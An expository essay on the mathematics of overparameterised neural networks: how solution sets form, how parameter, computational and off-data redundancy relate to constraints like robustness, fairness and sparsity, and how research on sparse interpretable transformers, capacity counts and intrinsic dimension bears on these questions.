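# Why overparameterised neural networks can satisfy many constraints at once: redundancy, lottery tickets and their limits

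## Parameters, constraints and the argument in outline

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers tune these until the function gives the outputs they want on a collection of examples. Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have far more parameters than their examples seem to require. These networks often fit their examples exactly. They can often also meet further requirements, such as resistance to small disturbances of the input, equal treatment of groups of people or refusal of dangerous requests, with little loss of accuracy. A common explanation is redundancy, meaning that a large network can produce the same correct behaviour in many ways, so at least one of them probably meets the extra requirements as well. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which can be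 true while others are false.

### Networks and training

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The width of a layer is the number of units in it. The weights and biases together are the parameters, and in a network where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, their number grows roughly with the square of the width. By the formula in *Neural Network Approximation* (DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, 2020), such a network with 784 inputs (a small greyscale image), two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten outputs has 1,796,010 parameters.

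The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over all the examples, and is zero only when every output is right. Gradient descent lowers the loss in steps. It starts from some setting of the parameters, usually a random one, finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of each step. The procedure stops where the slope is zero, which need not be at a minimum, as *On non-approximability of zero loss global L^2 minimizers by gradient descent* (2023) stresses.

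### Three sorts of constraint

A constraint here is any condition the trained network must meet. The most familiar kind fixes the output for a given input. Every training example does this, for instance by requiring that a particular photograph be labelled "cat". Robustness requires the same label for every slightly altered copy of the photograph, so it is also a constraint of this kind. Another example is a rule that a language model must decline a particular request.

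Other constraints concern a statistic over many outputs and leave each single output free. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, write demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, as an equation of this sort. Take a classifier that gives each person x a score f(x) and approves everyone who scores above 0.5. Parity then requires

P( f(x) > 0.5 | x in group j ) = P( f(x) > 0.5 ), for every group j,

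so that each group's approval rate equals the rate in the whole population. Nothing in the equation settles which individuals get approval. Statistical constraints can also be inequalities: Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, train a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70%.

The remaining constraints apply to the network's internals, regardless of its outputs. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of requiring at least half the weights to be zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code, with only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest cases, so that a person could trace how the model selects the quotation mark that closes a string. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*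 (2025) caps the size of the weight matrices throughout training, which limits how much a small change in the input can change the output. It reports competitive performance from a language model of 145 million parameters under these caps.

### Training as a system of equations

*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) treats training as solving simultaneous equations. The parameters are the unknowns, and each training example contributes one equation per network output, so n examples and c outputs give n × c equations. The image network above, trained on 60,000 labelled pictures, has 600,000 equations in about 1.8 million unknowns. A network is overparameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than independent constraints to satisfy. Interpolation means solving every equation, so that the network fits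 every training example exactly. The solution set contains all the parameter settings that satisfy the constraints in question.

Having more parameters than equations does not by itself guarantee that a neural network can satisfy all the equations. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) states that, for smooth networks and all but exceptional datasets, the solution set is either empty or a continuous surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of equations.

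A model small enough to solve by hand shows the possibilities. It has three weights and no hidden units, and its output is

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

Suppose a linear model with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ must output 1 on the input (1, 0, 1) and 2 on the input (0, 1, 1). This requires w₁ + w₃ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 2. The third weight can take any value t, which then determines the other two, so the solutions (1 − t, 2 − t, t) form a line in the three-dimensional space of weights.

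Adding a constraint on the internals, w₃ = 0, leaves only one point on the line, (1, 2, 0). The model still fits both examples perfectly, but its weights are no longer free to vary.

Suppose instead that the added constraint requires an output of 0 on the input (1, −1, 0). The output there is w₁ − w₂ = (1 − t) − (2 − t) = −1 for every t, so no point on the line satisfies the constraint. This input is the first example minus the second, so a linear model's output on it must be the difference of its outputs on those examples, 1 − 2. Counting equations and unknowns is misleading here because three linear equations in three unknowns have exactly one solution only when their left-hand sides are linearly independent, and the third left-hand side is the first minus the second. If the required output were −1, every point on the line would satisfy the constraint.

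### Conflicts of form and conflicts of demand

That failure comes from the limited form of the model, and a richer model removes it. We can add one ReLU unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₃) and contributes to the total with weight v. The unit outputs 0 on both original examples, so the model's output there stays the same. On (1, −1, 0) the unit outputs 1, so setting v = 1 raises the model's output from −1 to 0. The weights (1, 2, 0) with v = 1 now satisfy all four constraints, including the one that sets the third weight to zero.

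Enlarging the model does not help if the demands contradict each other. For example, no model can output both 1 and 3 on the input (1, 0, 1), because a function has only one output for each input.

This distinction appears in theorems about what networks can fit. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, study how large a ReLU network must be to fit any labels on N distinct inputs. The required size increases as the minimum distance between inputs shrinks, up to a point. When that distance is moderate, on the order of √(N log N) parameters suffice; when it is exponentially small in N, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to N. It never needs to grow faster than that, because an older construction by Zhang and colleagues, which Yang and Yang cite, fits any labels on N distinct inputs of dimension d with 2N +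 d parameters. If two inputs are identical but have different labels, no network of any size can fit both.

Conflicting demands are easy to spot when someone asks for a text to be entirely in capitals and entirely in lower case. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes how designers of instruction-following tests screen out such pairs before combining requirements for a language model. Conflicts are harder to spot in long documents of principles. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generates scenarios in which a model must choose between two legitimate principles that it cannot satisfy together. It also finds direct contradictions in the published specifications that developers use to guide training.

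Demands on a model can conflict even when no single input has contradictory requirements. For example, if the training records cover 100 people in each of two groups, and the labels approve 60 people in one group and 30 in the other, a model that reproduces every label approves 60% and 30%. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, so no network, however large, can achieve both parity and an exact fit on those records.

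In practice, it can be hard to tell which sort of conflict is present. Language models tend to satisfy a smaller share of their instructions as the list grows, but *Instruction Capacity* points out that the usual tests cannot separate the model's limits from the growing difficulty of following all the instructions at once. Even compatible instructions add to this difficulty, because they apply to the same text and each one rules out some answers that the others allow.

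### The argument as four claims

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form of the argument from abundance. Many datasets admit a large collection of models that predict about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect. On a set of credit records, seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, all reached 70% to 74% accuracy, and those that Rudin and colleagues examined further relied on different variables. A user can therefore search the collection for a model that is also fair. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes the hope of achieving fairness with little loss of accuracy as a main theme of research on such collections.

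Two features of that setting do not carry over to large networks. First, Rudin and colleagues write mainly about noisy tables of data, where "good" means about as accurate as the best model. This tolerance can allow parity where an exact fit would rule it out. Second, for simple classes of model, such as small decision trees, a computer can list every good model and check each against the extra requirement. Nobody can list every solution for a network with billions of weights, so training has to find a suitable one. For such networks, the argument needs four claims.

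- Existence: some setting of the parameters satisfies the original constraints.
- Reachability: training finds such a setting.
- Compatibility: among the settings that satisfy the original constraints, some satisfy the added ones too.
- Generalisation: what holds on the training data also holds on new data.

The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns existence. It is the claim that a large untrained network contains much smaller subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can match the whole network when trained alone from their original weights. A further conjecture, that large networks train well because they contain more candidate tickets, concerns reachability.

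The other claims can hold even when no exact solution exists, if they are about the best available fit. For example, no straight line passes through a thousand noisy points, yet gradient descent finds the best line. Requiring the line to slope upwards may not worsen the fit, and the line may predict new points about as well as old ones. Liu and colleagues caution that an exact solution may also not exist for networks with billions of parameters, because their training datasets often impose a comparable number of constraints, even though the early course of training looks overparameterised.

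Reachability fails in the three-weight model. DeVore and colleagues show that gradient descent on an overparameterised linear model, with suitably small steps, ends at the exact solution nearest to its starting point. If it starts at zero, that solution is (0, 1, 1), so it never reaches the solution with w₃ = 0, which also fits both examples. In nonlinear models, gradient descent can even move away from an exact solution. Chemnitz and colleagues take a model with two weights a and b and loss (1 − ab)², so every pair whose product is 1 fits perfectly. By their stability condition, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 can settle only near pairs with a² + b² no greater than 4. It can settle at (1, 1), but if it starts just beside (2.5, 0.4), its steps overshoot by more each time until it moves to a flatter part of the solution set.

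The extra constraint in the three-weight model could be included in training, usually as a penalty added to the loss with a fixed coefficient, but Ramirez and colleagues show that this method can also miss the solution. They minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε. But for any coefficient c, cos x + c sin x is lowest at an end of the interval, so the penalty method either breaks the limit or leaves cos x at its maximum. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training finds the solution, so the failure comes from the procedure rather than the constraints.

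In the same small model, compatibility fails when we also require an output of 0 on (1, −1, 0). Exact fits exist and training reaches one, but none of them meets the added requirement. In real networks the failure is usually a matter of degree. Gao and colleagues found the pattern expected from a conflict of form. Forcing more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its predictions worse, while enlarging the model with the number of nonzero weights held constant improved both its predictions and its readability.

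A model can fit its training data exactly and still fail to generalise. If the true rule behind the two examples is (1, 2, 0), the correct output on the new input (1, 1, 0) is 3, but the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero gives 1. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (2023) recounts that popular image classifiers can fit their training pictures exactly even after researchers replace the labels with random ones, which leaves no pattern to carry over to new pictures. Barthakur and Chamon note that the exact fits of an overparameterised model do not all perform equally well, so performance depends heavily on which one the training algorithm selects. Ramirez and colleagues, who favour hard constraints, concede that the added constraints may also hold on the training data but not on new data. For example, a lender's model may approve every group at the same rate in the training records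 but at unequal rates among next year's applicants.

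## Three kinds of redundancy and the constraints each helps with

Many of the parameter settings that fit the data compute the same function by the same steps and differ only in their weights. The argument from abundance is therefore wrong to count every setting as another chance to meet an added requirement. The amount of choice depends on what varies between solutions. In parameter redundancy, only the weights vary. In computational redundancy, the network reaches the same outputs by different internal steps. In off-data redundancy, the outputs agree on every training example but differ on other inputs.

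### Different parameters, same computation

Take a network with two inputs and one ReLU unit,

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂).

On the input (2, 1), the unit outputs 3 and the network outputs 9. If we double the unit's input weights from 2 and −1 to 4 and −2, the unit outputs 6. If we then halve its output weight from 3 to 1.5, the network outputs 9 again. This works on every input, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. We can use any positive factor in place of 2, as long as we divide the output weight by it, so even a single unit has infinitely many parameter settings that compute the same function.

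We can also replace the unit with two copies whose output weights add up to 3, such as 1.5 and 1.5, or 5 and −2. In a network with several units, we can swap any two in the same layer if their weights move with them. A layer of 1,000 different units has 1,000! orderings, a number with 2,568 digits, and every ordering computes the same function.

Most language models are transformers, which have a further freedom of this sort. Transformers are built around attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out that two of the weight matrices in each head affect the output only through their product. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product.

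### Different computation, same behaviour

A network can find the larger of two numbers in more than one way. It can take the second number and add the amount, if any, by which the first exceeds it:

x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

It can also add half the sum of the numbers to half the distance between them:

½(x₁ + x₂) + ½|x₁ − x₂|.

On (5, 3), the first formula gives 3 + 2 and the second gives 4 + 1. The formulas agree on every input but lead to different networks. A ReLU unit blocks negative values, so passing a number through unchanged takes two units, and computing a distance takes two more. The first formula needs three hidden units and seven nonzero weights, while the second needs four units and twelve weights. The second network also has a unit that responds to the sum of the inputs. The first network has no such unit, and rescaling, swapping or copying its units will not produce one.

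*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how much the internals of a two-layer linear network can vary. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing these weights with QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged, because Q and its inverse cancel. If Q only reorders or rescales the hidden units, the change is an example of parameter redundancy. A general Q mixes the units, so each one responds to a different combination of inputs.

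This leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could choose weights for which the hidden activity on a set of items, when plotted, forms the shape of an elephant, while the network still performed its task perfectly. They also reshaped the hidden activity of a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, into a picture of two elephants. This second result is slightly weaker evidence because the procedure held only the predicted digit fixed, and only on the training images, so the network's answers on other images could change.

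### Same training outputs, different outputs elsewhere

Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the correct output equals the input each time. The function f(x) = x fits, and so does

f(x) = x + v · max(0, x − 2)

for every value of v, because the added unit outputs zero on all three examples. At x = 3 the output is 3 + v. If an added constraint requires an output of 0 there, v = −3 satisfies it without disturbing the fit. The same choice also changes the output at x = 4 from 4 to −2, which nobody asked for. To control both values independently, the network needs another unit, for example one that switches on at 3.

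The same thing happens in larger networks when the training inputs leave some directions unused. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights on that pixel can take any value without affecting the training outputs. Braun and colleagues compared this freedom with other kinds of redundancy in digit classifiers trained from eight random starting points. In some copies of each network, they changed the weights along unused input directions. In others, they rescaled units, duplicated units or added idle ones. They then added noise to the test images. Only the changes along unused directions made the networks more sensitive to noise, because the other changes preserved the network's output on every input.

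All of this assumes that the solutions agree exactly on the training data. Equal accuracy is a looser standard, since two classifiers can each misjudge 10 people out of 100 without misjudging the same 10. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this as a problem for counting solutions by their loss, because networks with the same average loss can be different functions. They propose measuring the average squared difference between each network's outputs and those of a reference network on the training inputs. When that difference is zero, the two networks agree on every training example, though they may still disagree elsewhere. Rudin and colleagues use the looser standard of equal accuracy, which can leave room for parity even within the training records.

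### Which constraints each kind can meet

Robustness and refusal constrain a network's outputs on inputs that are mostly absent from the training data, such as altered photographs or newly worded requests. Only off-data redundancy leaves any choice over those outputs. The same is true of demographic parity among future applicants.

Parameter redundancy and computational redundancy can help only with constraints on the network's internals. Suppose an engineer caps every weight at 2, and a unit has an input weight of 8 and an output weight of 0.5. Dividing the first by 4 and multiplying the second by 4 makes both weights 2, which satisfies the cap. But the network's output still rises by 4 for every unit of input, so the cap hasn't made the network more robust. These kinds of redundancy are more useful for meeting a sparsity constraint, because merging duplicate units removes weights without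 changing the function, and switching from the averaging formula to the other one removes five more.

Another constraint on the internals is that the network should keep working when its weights are slightly wrong. For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions least affected by random errors in the weights are those that minimise

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the training inputs, so the first term measures the total hidden activity and the second the size of the output weights. (The proof scales the errors in each layer to simplify the formula.) All these solutions have the same hidden activity up to rotation and reflection. The constraint thus removes nearly all the freedom that allowed the elephant, even though it leaves the training outputs unchanged. In the digit classifiers, networks with rescaled, idle or duplicated units lost accuracy faster than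 the originals as the weight errors grew. Duplicates held up better than the other altered networks, because the errors in two copies partly cancel.

Spare units can still affect behaviour later if someone retrains them. If the two copies of the unit from the first example have output weights of 3 and 0, the second contributes nothing, so we can change its input weights until it computes max(0, x₂ − 2x₁) and then give it a nonzero output weight. The new unit outputs zero wherever the original is active. If every training example has 2x₁ at least as large as x₂, the training outputs stay the same, while inputs with x₂ greater than 2x₁ get new outputs.

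Gradient descent can also separate two copies that are not exactly alike. Copies with the same input and output weights receive the same gradient, so they stay identical unless something such as random noise makes their updates differ. Braun and colleagues argue that, because many weight settings give the same function, a network can in principle change its weights to learn something new without losing what it already does. They do not show that training on a second task would find such settings.

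### Copies and idle units in trained networks

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a wide network is spare in this way, using image classifiers trained at widths from a quarter of the usual width to four times it. They counted removable units by switching off random sets of units and finding how many the network could lose before more than 20% of its predicted labels on test images changed. They also counted repeated units, whose activity is close to a weighted sum of the activity of other units in the same layer, allowing 5% of the variation in activity to go unexplained.

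On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each doubling of the width multiplied the number of removable units by 3.15 to 3.86 on average, depending on the network, and the number of repeated units by 1.79 to 2.20. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the factors were 1.97 to 2.69 for removable units and 2.21 to 2.59 for repeated ones. A factor above 2 means that these units make up a growing share of the network. The number of remaining units also increased with width, but more slowly, so only part of the extra width goes into redundant units.

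Repeated units also more than doubled in the CIFAR-10 networks trained on random labels, so such an increase is not evidence that a network will do well on new data. Otherwise identical networks tended to develop removable units when their random starting weights were smaller, and repeated units when those weights were larger.

A repeated unit is not always removable. Casper and colleagues show this with a construction in which two identical units have large output weights of opposite sign. If the weights are 50.5 and −49.5, the pair acts like one unit with an output weight of 1, but deleting either unit changes the output greatly. Their threshold for removable units also allows the network to change its answer on a fifth of the test images. This preserves the network's function only roughly, so the counts of removable units are not counts of exact duplicates.

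Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for larger groups of units that carry the same information. They kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer, switched off the rest and tested the network without retraining it. When the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, about 50 of the 512 units were enough to fit almost all the training images. CIFAR-10 required about 100 of 512 units, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, required about 200 of 1,024. Above these sizes, a linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activity almost perfectly from the subset, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. The digit network's layer therefore held roughly ten noisy copies of the same information, and the layers of the other two held roughly five each.

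Noisy copies improve accuracy more than exact duplicates, which add nothing, because each noisy copy helps to cancel the noise in the others. As Doimo and colleagues enlarged the subset, its test error approached that of a large ensemble of networks. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the subset's size, the same rate at which averaging repeated measurements reduces random error.

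The copies appeared only in networks that reached zero training error and were trained with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. A network trained on ImageNet showed no such copies even with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, four times the standard number. It still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of the layer could not replace the whole. Casper and colleagues did find repeated units on ImageNet, and they saw only modest effects from weight decay. Their test was less strict, because it counted any unit that the others could nearly replace, while Doimo and colleagues required a random subset to carry everything that the full layer carries.

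Both sets of results suggest that the number of parameters overstates the range of behaviour available to a wide network. Much of the added width in these image classifiers went into near-copies and removable units, which add little to that range unless further training repurposes them.

### Is there a readable network among the equally good ones?

Researchers who want to understand networks have hoped that redundancy would help them. If a large network has a vast set of equally accurate solutions, some may be simple enough for a person to read. Paths of low loss often connect separately trained solutions, so it might be possible to move along such a path from an opaque network to a readable one. Some forms of simplicity are easy to write as equations. For example, a unit can be removed if all its output weights are zero, so one could look for a solution where this holds, delete the unit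 and repeat.

Redundancy also makes networks harder to interpret. Suppose one unit is exactly twice as active as another on every training input. Then we can raise the output weight of the less active unit by 2 and lower that of the more active one by 1 without changing any training output. Anyone who interprets those two weights is therefore interpreting an arbitrary choice. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources of such free parameters, though they do not claim the list is complete: this kind of dependence between activities, a similar dependence between the gradients that reach a layer, and ReLU units that switch on for the same examples. They propose describing networks in a form that these free choices do not affect, which they expect to be easier to interpret. The case for this is mainly theoretical.

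The main objection to the hope of a free readable solution comes from superposition. This is the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have units, by spreading each concept over several units. Three concepts can share two units if each concept has its own direction in the plane of the two activities, 120 degrees from the others:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

To check for a concept, we multiply the two activities by the numbers in its direction, add the results and apply a ReLU. If the concept is present, this gives 1. If one of the others is present, the sum is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. This works perfectly as long as only one concept is present at a time. If each unit may represent only one concept, two units can represent only two concepts, so the network must either lose the third or add units. Adding units may not solve this, because training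 can use them for finer distinctions that each reduce the loss a little.

The disagreement depends largely on what "equally good" means. A network with spare capacity may have a readable solution that matches the accuracy of a smaller network, even if it has none that matches the best accuracy possible at its own size. Width alone does not seem to produce readable solutions. Casper and colleagues generated the images that most strongly activate individual units in narrow and wide networks, and used the smoothness of those images as a rough measure of how interpretable the units were. The results varied by layer, and neither width had a consistent advantage.

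The weight-sparse language models of Gao and colleagues are a more direct test, because their training enforces simplicity. Each training step ends by setting all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with the rest frozen at its average activity. The fewer connections this part had, the more readable they judged the model to be.

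The sparse models needed parts roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code about equally well. The part that closes a string with the right quotation mark has only nine connections. Gao and colleagues found that, to match the depth of nested brackets, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests that the sparse model's readable mechanism has something in common with theirs.

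At a fixed size, these models trade accuracy for readability, as we would expect from the objection from superposition, but both improve when the model gets larger but keeps the same number of nonzero weights. A larger matrix has more places to put those weights, so the larger model can do everything the smaller one can, with fewer connections per unit. This supports the hope that a large enough network can be readable at a given level of accuracy, though it does not show that a network can become readable without losing some of the accuracy possible at its size.

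Gao and colleagues also estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. They had not managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. They trained these models from scratch, so the results do not show that an existing model can be moved to a readable solution. As a first step in that direction, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with translations between the two models' internal activity. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activity. The ordinary model then became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment of this kind had a weaker effect.

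Even the sparse models are only partly readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. In the strictest version, the rule had to hold up reliably across ten samples of new text.

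By that standard, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from a model by Gao and colleagues had a working description, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters. The most informative comparison is between two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, only one of which had to be sparse. The share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the other. Forcing most weights to zero made the remaining ones about six times as likely to have a simple description, but more than 90% of them still had none that passed the test.

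## How large the solution set is and what each constraint removes

Chemnitz and colleagues give the dimension of the solution set as the number of parameters minus the number of equations. This rule goes back at least to Cooper (2018), *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. Cooper's theorem states that a network with d parameters and b outputs, trained on n examples, generically has a smooth zero-loss surface of dimension d − bn, which may be empty.

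### Counting dimensions

A network with 10 million parameters and ten outputs, trained on 50,000 examples, must satisfy 10 × 50,000 = 500,000 equations to fit every example exactly. The set of solutions, if any exist, therefore has 9,500,000 dimensions. At a typical solution, the loss rises in 500,000 independent directions and is flat to second order in the other 95%.

A model with two weights shows why the theorem needs the word "generically". Suppose the model's output on its only training example is a² + b². If the target is 1, the solutions form a circle, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1, as the formula predicts. If the target is 0, the only solution is the point (0, 0), which has dimension 0, so the formula fails, but changing the target to 0.01 gives a circle again. Cooper proves that an arbitrarily small change to the training targets always removes such exceptions. If the target is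 −1, there is no solution, and no small change to the target produces one, which is why the theorem allows the surface to be empty.

The exception occurs at (0, 0) because slightly changing either weight there has no first-order effect on the output. In general, the equations are independent at a solution if the tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the outputs, is invertible.

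Cooper also shows that the surface cannot be empty if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples and the units are smoothed ReLUs. The proof orders the examples along some direction and gives each one a unit that switches on just before it. The first example activates only the first unit, so that unit's output weight can set the first output. The second example also activates the second unit, whose output weight can then set the second output without changing the first, and so on. For 50,000 examples, this takes 50,000 units in one layer. The smaller constructions of Yang and Yang show that the condition is not necessary.

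By the same count, each further equation removes one dimension from the solution set. Fixing the network's average score on a separate group of people adds one equation, and fixing all ten outputs on a slightly altered copy of a training picture adds ten. With 19 altered copies of every picture, there are 10 million equations in total and no dimensions left.

Robustness, however, requires only the right label on the altered copies, not exact outputs. This requirement is an inequality, which normally removes part of the surface but leaves the rest with its full dimension, so we have to measure volume to know how much it removes.

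### From dimension to volume

A solution set can have a high dimension and still be almost impossible to hit at random. Suppose we accept a small loss instead of zero in the network above, and this tolerance allows half of the starting range in each of the 500,000 steep directions and the whole range in the others. A random draw of the weights then succeeds with probability 2 to the power −500,000, which has more than 150,000 zeros after the decimal point.

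For a linear classifier, we can count exactly how many sets of labels are within reach. The classifier has N weights and labels an input positive if the weighted sum of its features is above zero. Take P points in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. The engineer Thomas Cover's count gives the number of labellings that some choice of weights produces:

2 × [ C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1) ],

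where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. With three weights, the classifier soon runs out of labellings:

| Points | Possible labellings | Labellings the classifier can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 58 |

The formula comes from counting regions in the space of weights. Each data point defines a plane through the origin, with the weights that label it positive on one side and the rest on the other, so each region between the planes corresponds to one labelling. Three planes make eight regions. A fourth plane crosses six of them and splits each in two, for a total of 14.

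The fraction of all labellings that the classifier can produce equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This fraction is exactly one half when there are twice as many points as weights, and for large classifiers it falls sharply around that ratio. A classifier with 1,000 weights can produce all but about one in a million labellings of 1,800 points, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 points.

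Even when a labelling is possible, the weights that produce it may fill little of the weight space. Eight points divide the weight directions of the small classifier into 58 regions, so the correct labelling gets 1/58 of the directions on average. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2025) reviews the physicist Elizabeth Gardner's calculation of the typical size of such a region for large N. In her calculation, the inputs are random, the labels are set by coin flips, and the weights lie on a sphere. Each example restricts the weights to half the sphere, and the solution space is the intersection of these halves.

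Averaged over the random labels, each example halves the volume of solutions, leaving a fraction 2^−P after P examples. A few datasets with unusually large solution spaces dominate this average, so it doesn't describe the typical case. Gardner therefore averaged the logarithm of the volume, which does. She tracked the overlap q between two randomly chosen solutions, measured as the cosine of the angle between them. With no examples, q is 0. As examples are added, the solutions become more alike, and q approaches 1 as the volume shrinks to zero. With more examples than that, a typical dataset has no solution.

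The same calculation can include a safety margin κ, the distance that every example must keep from the boundary between the two labels. If we let q approach 1 in the equation that Malatesta gives, the largest possible ratio α of examples to weights satisfies

1/α = ∫ (x + κ)² φ(x) dx, taken over all x above −κ,

where φ is the standard bell curve. With no margin, α is 2, in agreement with Cover's count. A margin of 0.5 lowers it to 0.96, and a margin of 1 lowers it to 0.52. For comparison, a random boundary typically lies at a distance of about 1 from an input. Insisting on a margin of 1 therefore costs this classifier nearly three quarters of the examples it could otherwise fit.

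Margins also affect the shape of the solution space. With a margin of zero or more, the space is convex, so the shortest arc between any two solutions stays inside it. If we allow each example to be on the wrong side by up to a distance c, each example removes only a cap from the sphere. The remaining space is not convex, and with enough examples it can break into separate pieces.

The solution space stays connected, however, if some choice of weights puts every example on the right side of the boundary by at least c. The space is then star-shaped, so the shortest arc from this robust solution to any other stays within the tolerance. Along such an arc, an example's distance from the boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side, follows a sine wave. A wave that starts at c or above needs at least half a turn to dip below −c and return, and the shortest arc is less than half a turn. The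 argument relies on the classifier being linear, so it does not carry over to deep networks.

### How many random directions reach a solution

We can also measure a solution set by how many dimensions a random search space needs to intersect it. Two flat surfaces in random positions meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. If the solution set of the 10-million-parameter network were flat, training along 500,000 random directions could reach it. Real solution sets are curved, and training usually stops at a small loss above zero.

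*How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (Larsen, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tested this on image classifiers with between 20,500 and 272,500 parameters. They chose a random starting point and a set of random directions, then trained the network only along combinations of those directions. As the number of directions passed a threshold, the chance of reaching a given loss jumped from nearly zero to nearly one. Lower losses required more directions, but the thresholds they measured were a small fraction of the number of parameters. Their largest search spaces had 4,096 directions, which is 1.5% of the number of parameters in the largest network.

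Their explanation depends on how large the set of good settings looks from the starting point. They project the set onto a sphere around that point and measure its average extent w in a random direction, scaled so that w² acts as a dimension. The threshold is then about d − w². They compare this to looking at the night sky in a random direction, where one is more likely to see the moon the closer one is to it. In line with this, training the whole network for 4 to 16 steps before restricting it reduced the number of directions needed for high accuracy.

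A bowl-shaped loss illustrates the effect of distance. Let R be the distance from the start to the bottom, and let r be how far the region of acceptable loss extends along one axis. Larsen and colleagues show that this axis adds roughly r²/(R² + r²) to w². Suppose there are 1,000 parameters, and the region extends 10R along half the axes and R/10 along the others. The long axes add about 495 and the short ones about 5, so about 500 random directions suffice. If we start ten times closer to the bottom and keep the region the same, the long axes add about 500 and the short ones about 250, so about 250 directions suffice.

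Between 20 and 60 directions were enough to match the full network's accuracy when they were taken from an earlier run of that network instead of chosen at random. This figure overstates how well small search spaces work, because finding the directions required training every parameter first. The theory is also incomplete, because it guarantees only that a large enough random space intersects the convex hull of the projected set. The hull can be larger than the set itself, so the space may miss the set.

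*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea precise by defining the intrinsic dimension of a set as the smallest k for which a random k-dimensional flat surface meets the set with probability one. In three-dimensional space, a random line always meets a given plane, so the plane's intrinsic dimension is 1. A random line or plane can miss a sphere, so the sphere's intrinsic dimension is 3. Yet the plane and the sphere are both two-dimensional surfaces, so Cooper's count is the same for both.

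They then calculate the intrinsic dimension of the solution set for a two-layer ReLU network with D inputs and M hidden units that learns to copy a smaller network with R hidden units from unlimited data. When D is at least 5, it is between R(D − 2) + M and R(D + 1) + M. If D is 100, M is 1,000 and R is 10, the larger network has 102,000 parameters, but its solution set has an intrinsic dimension between 1,980 and 2,010.

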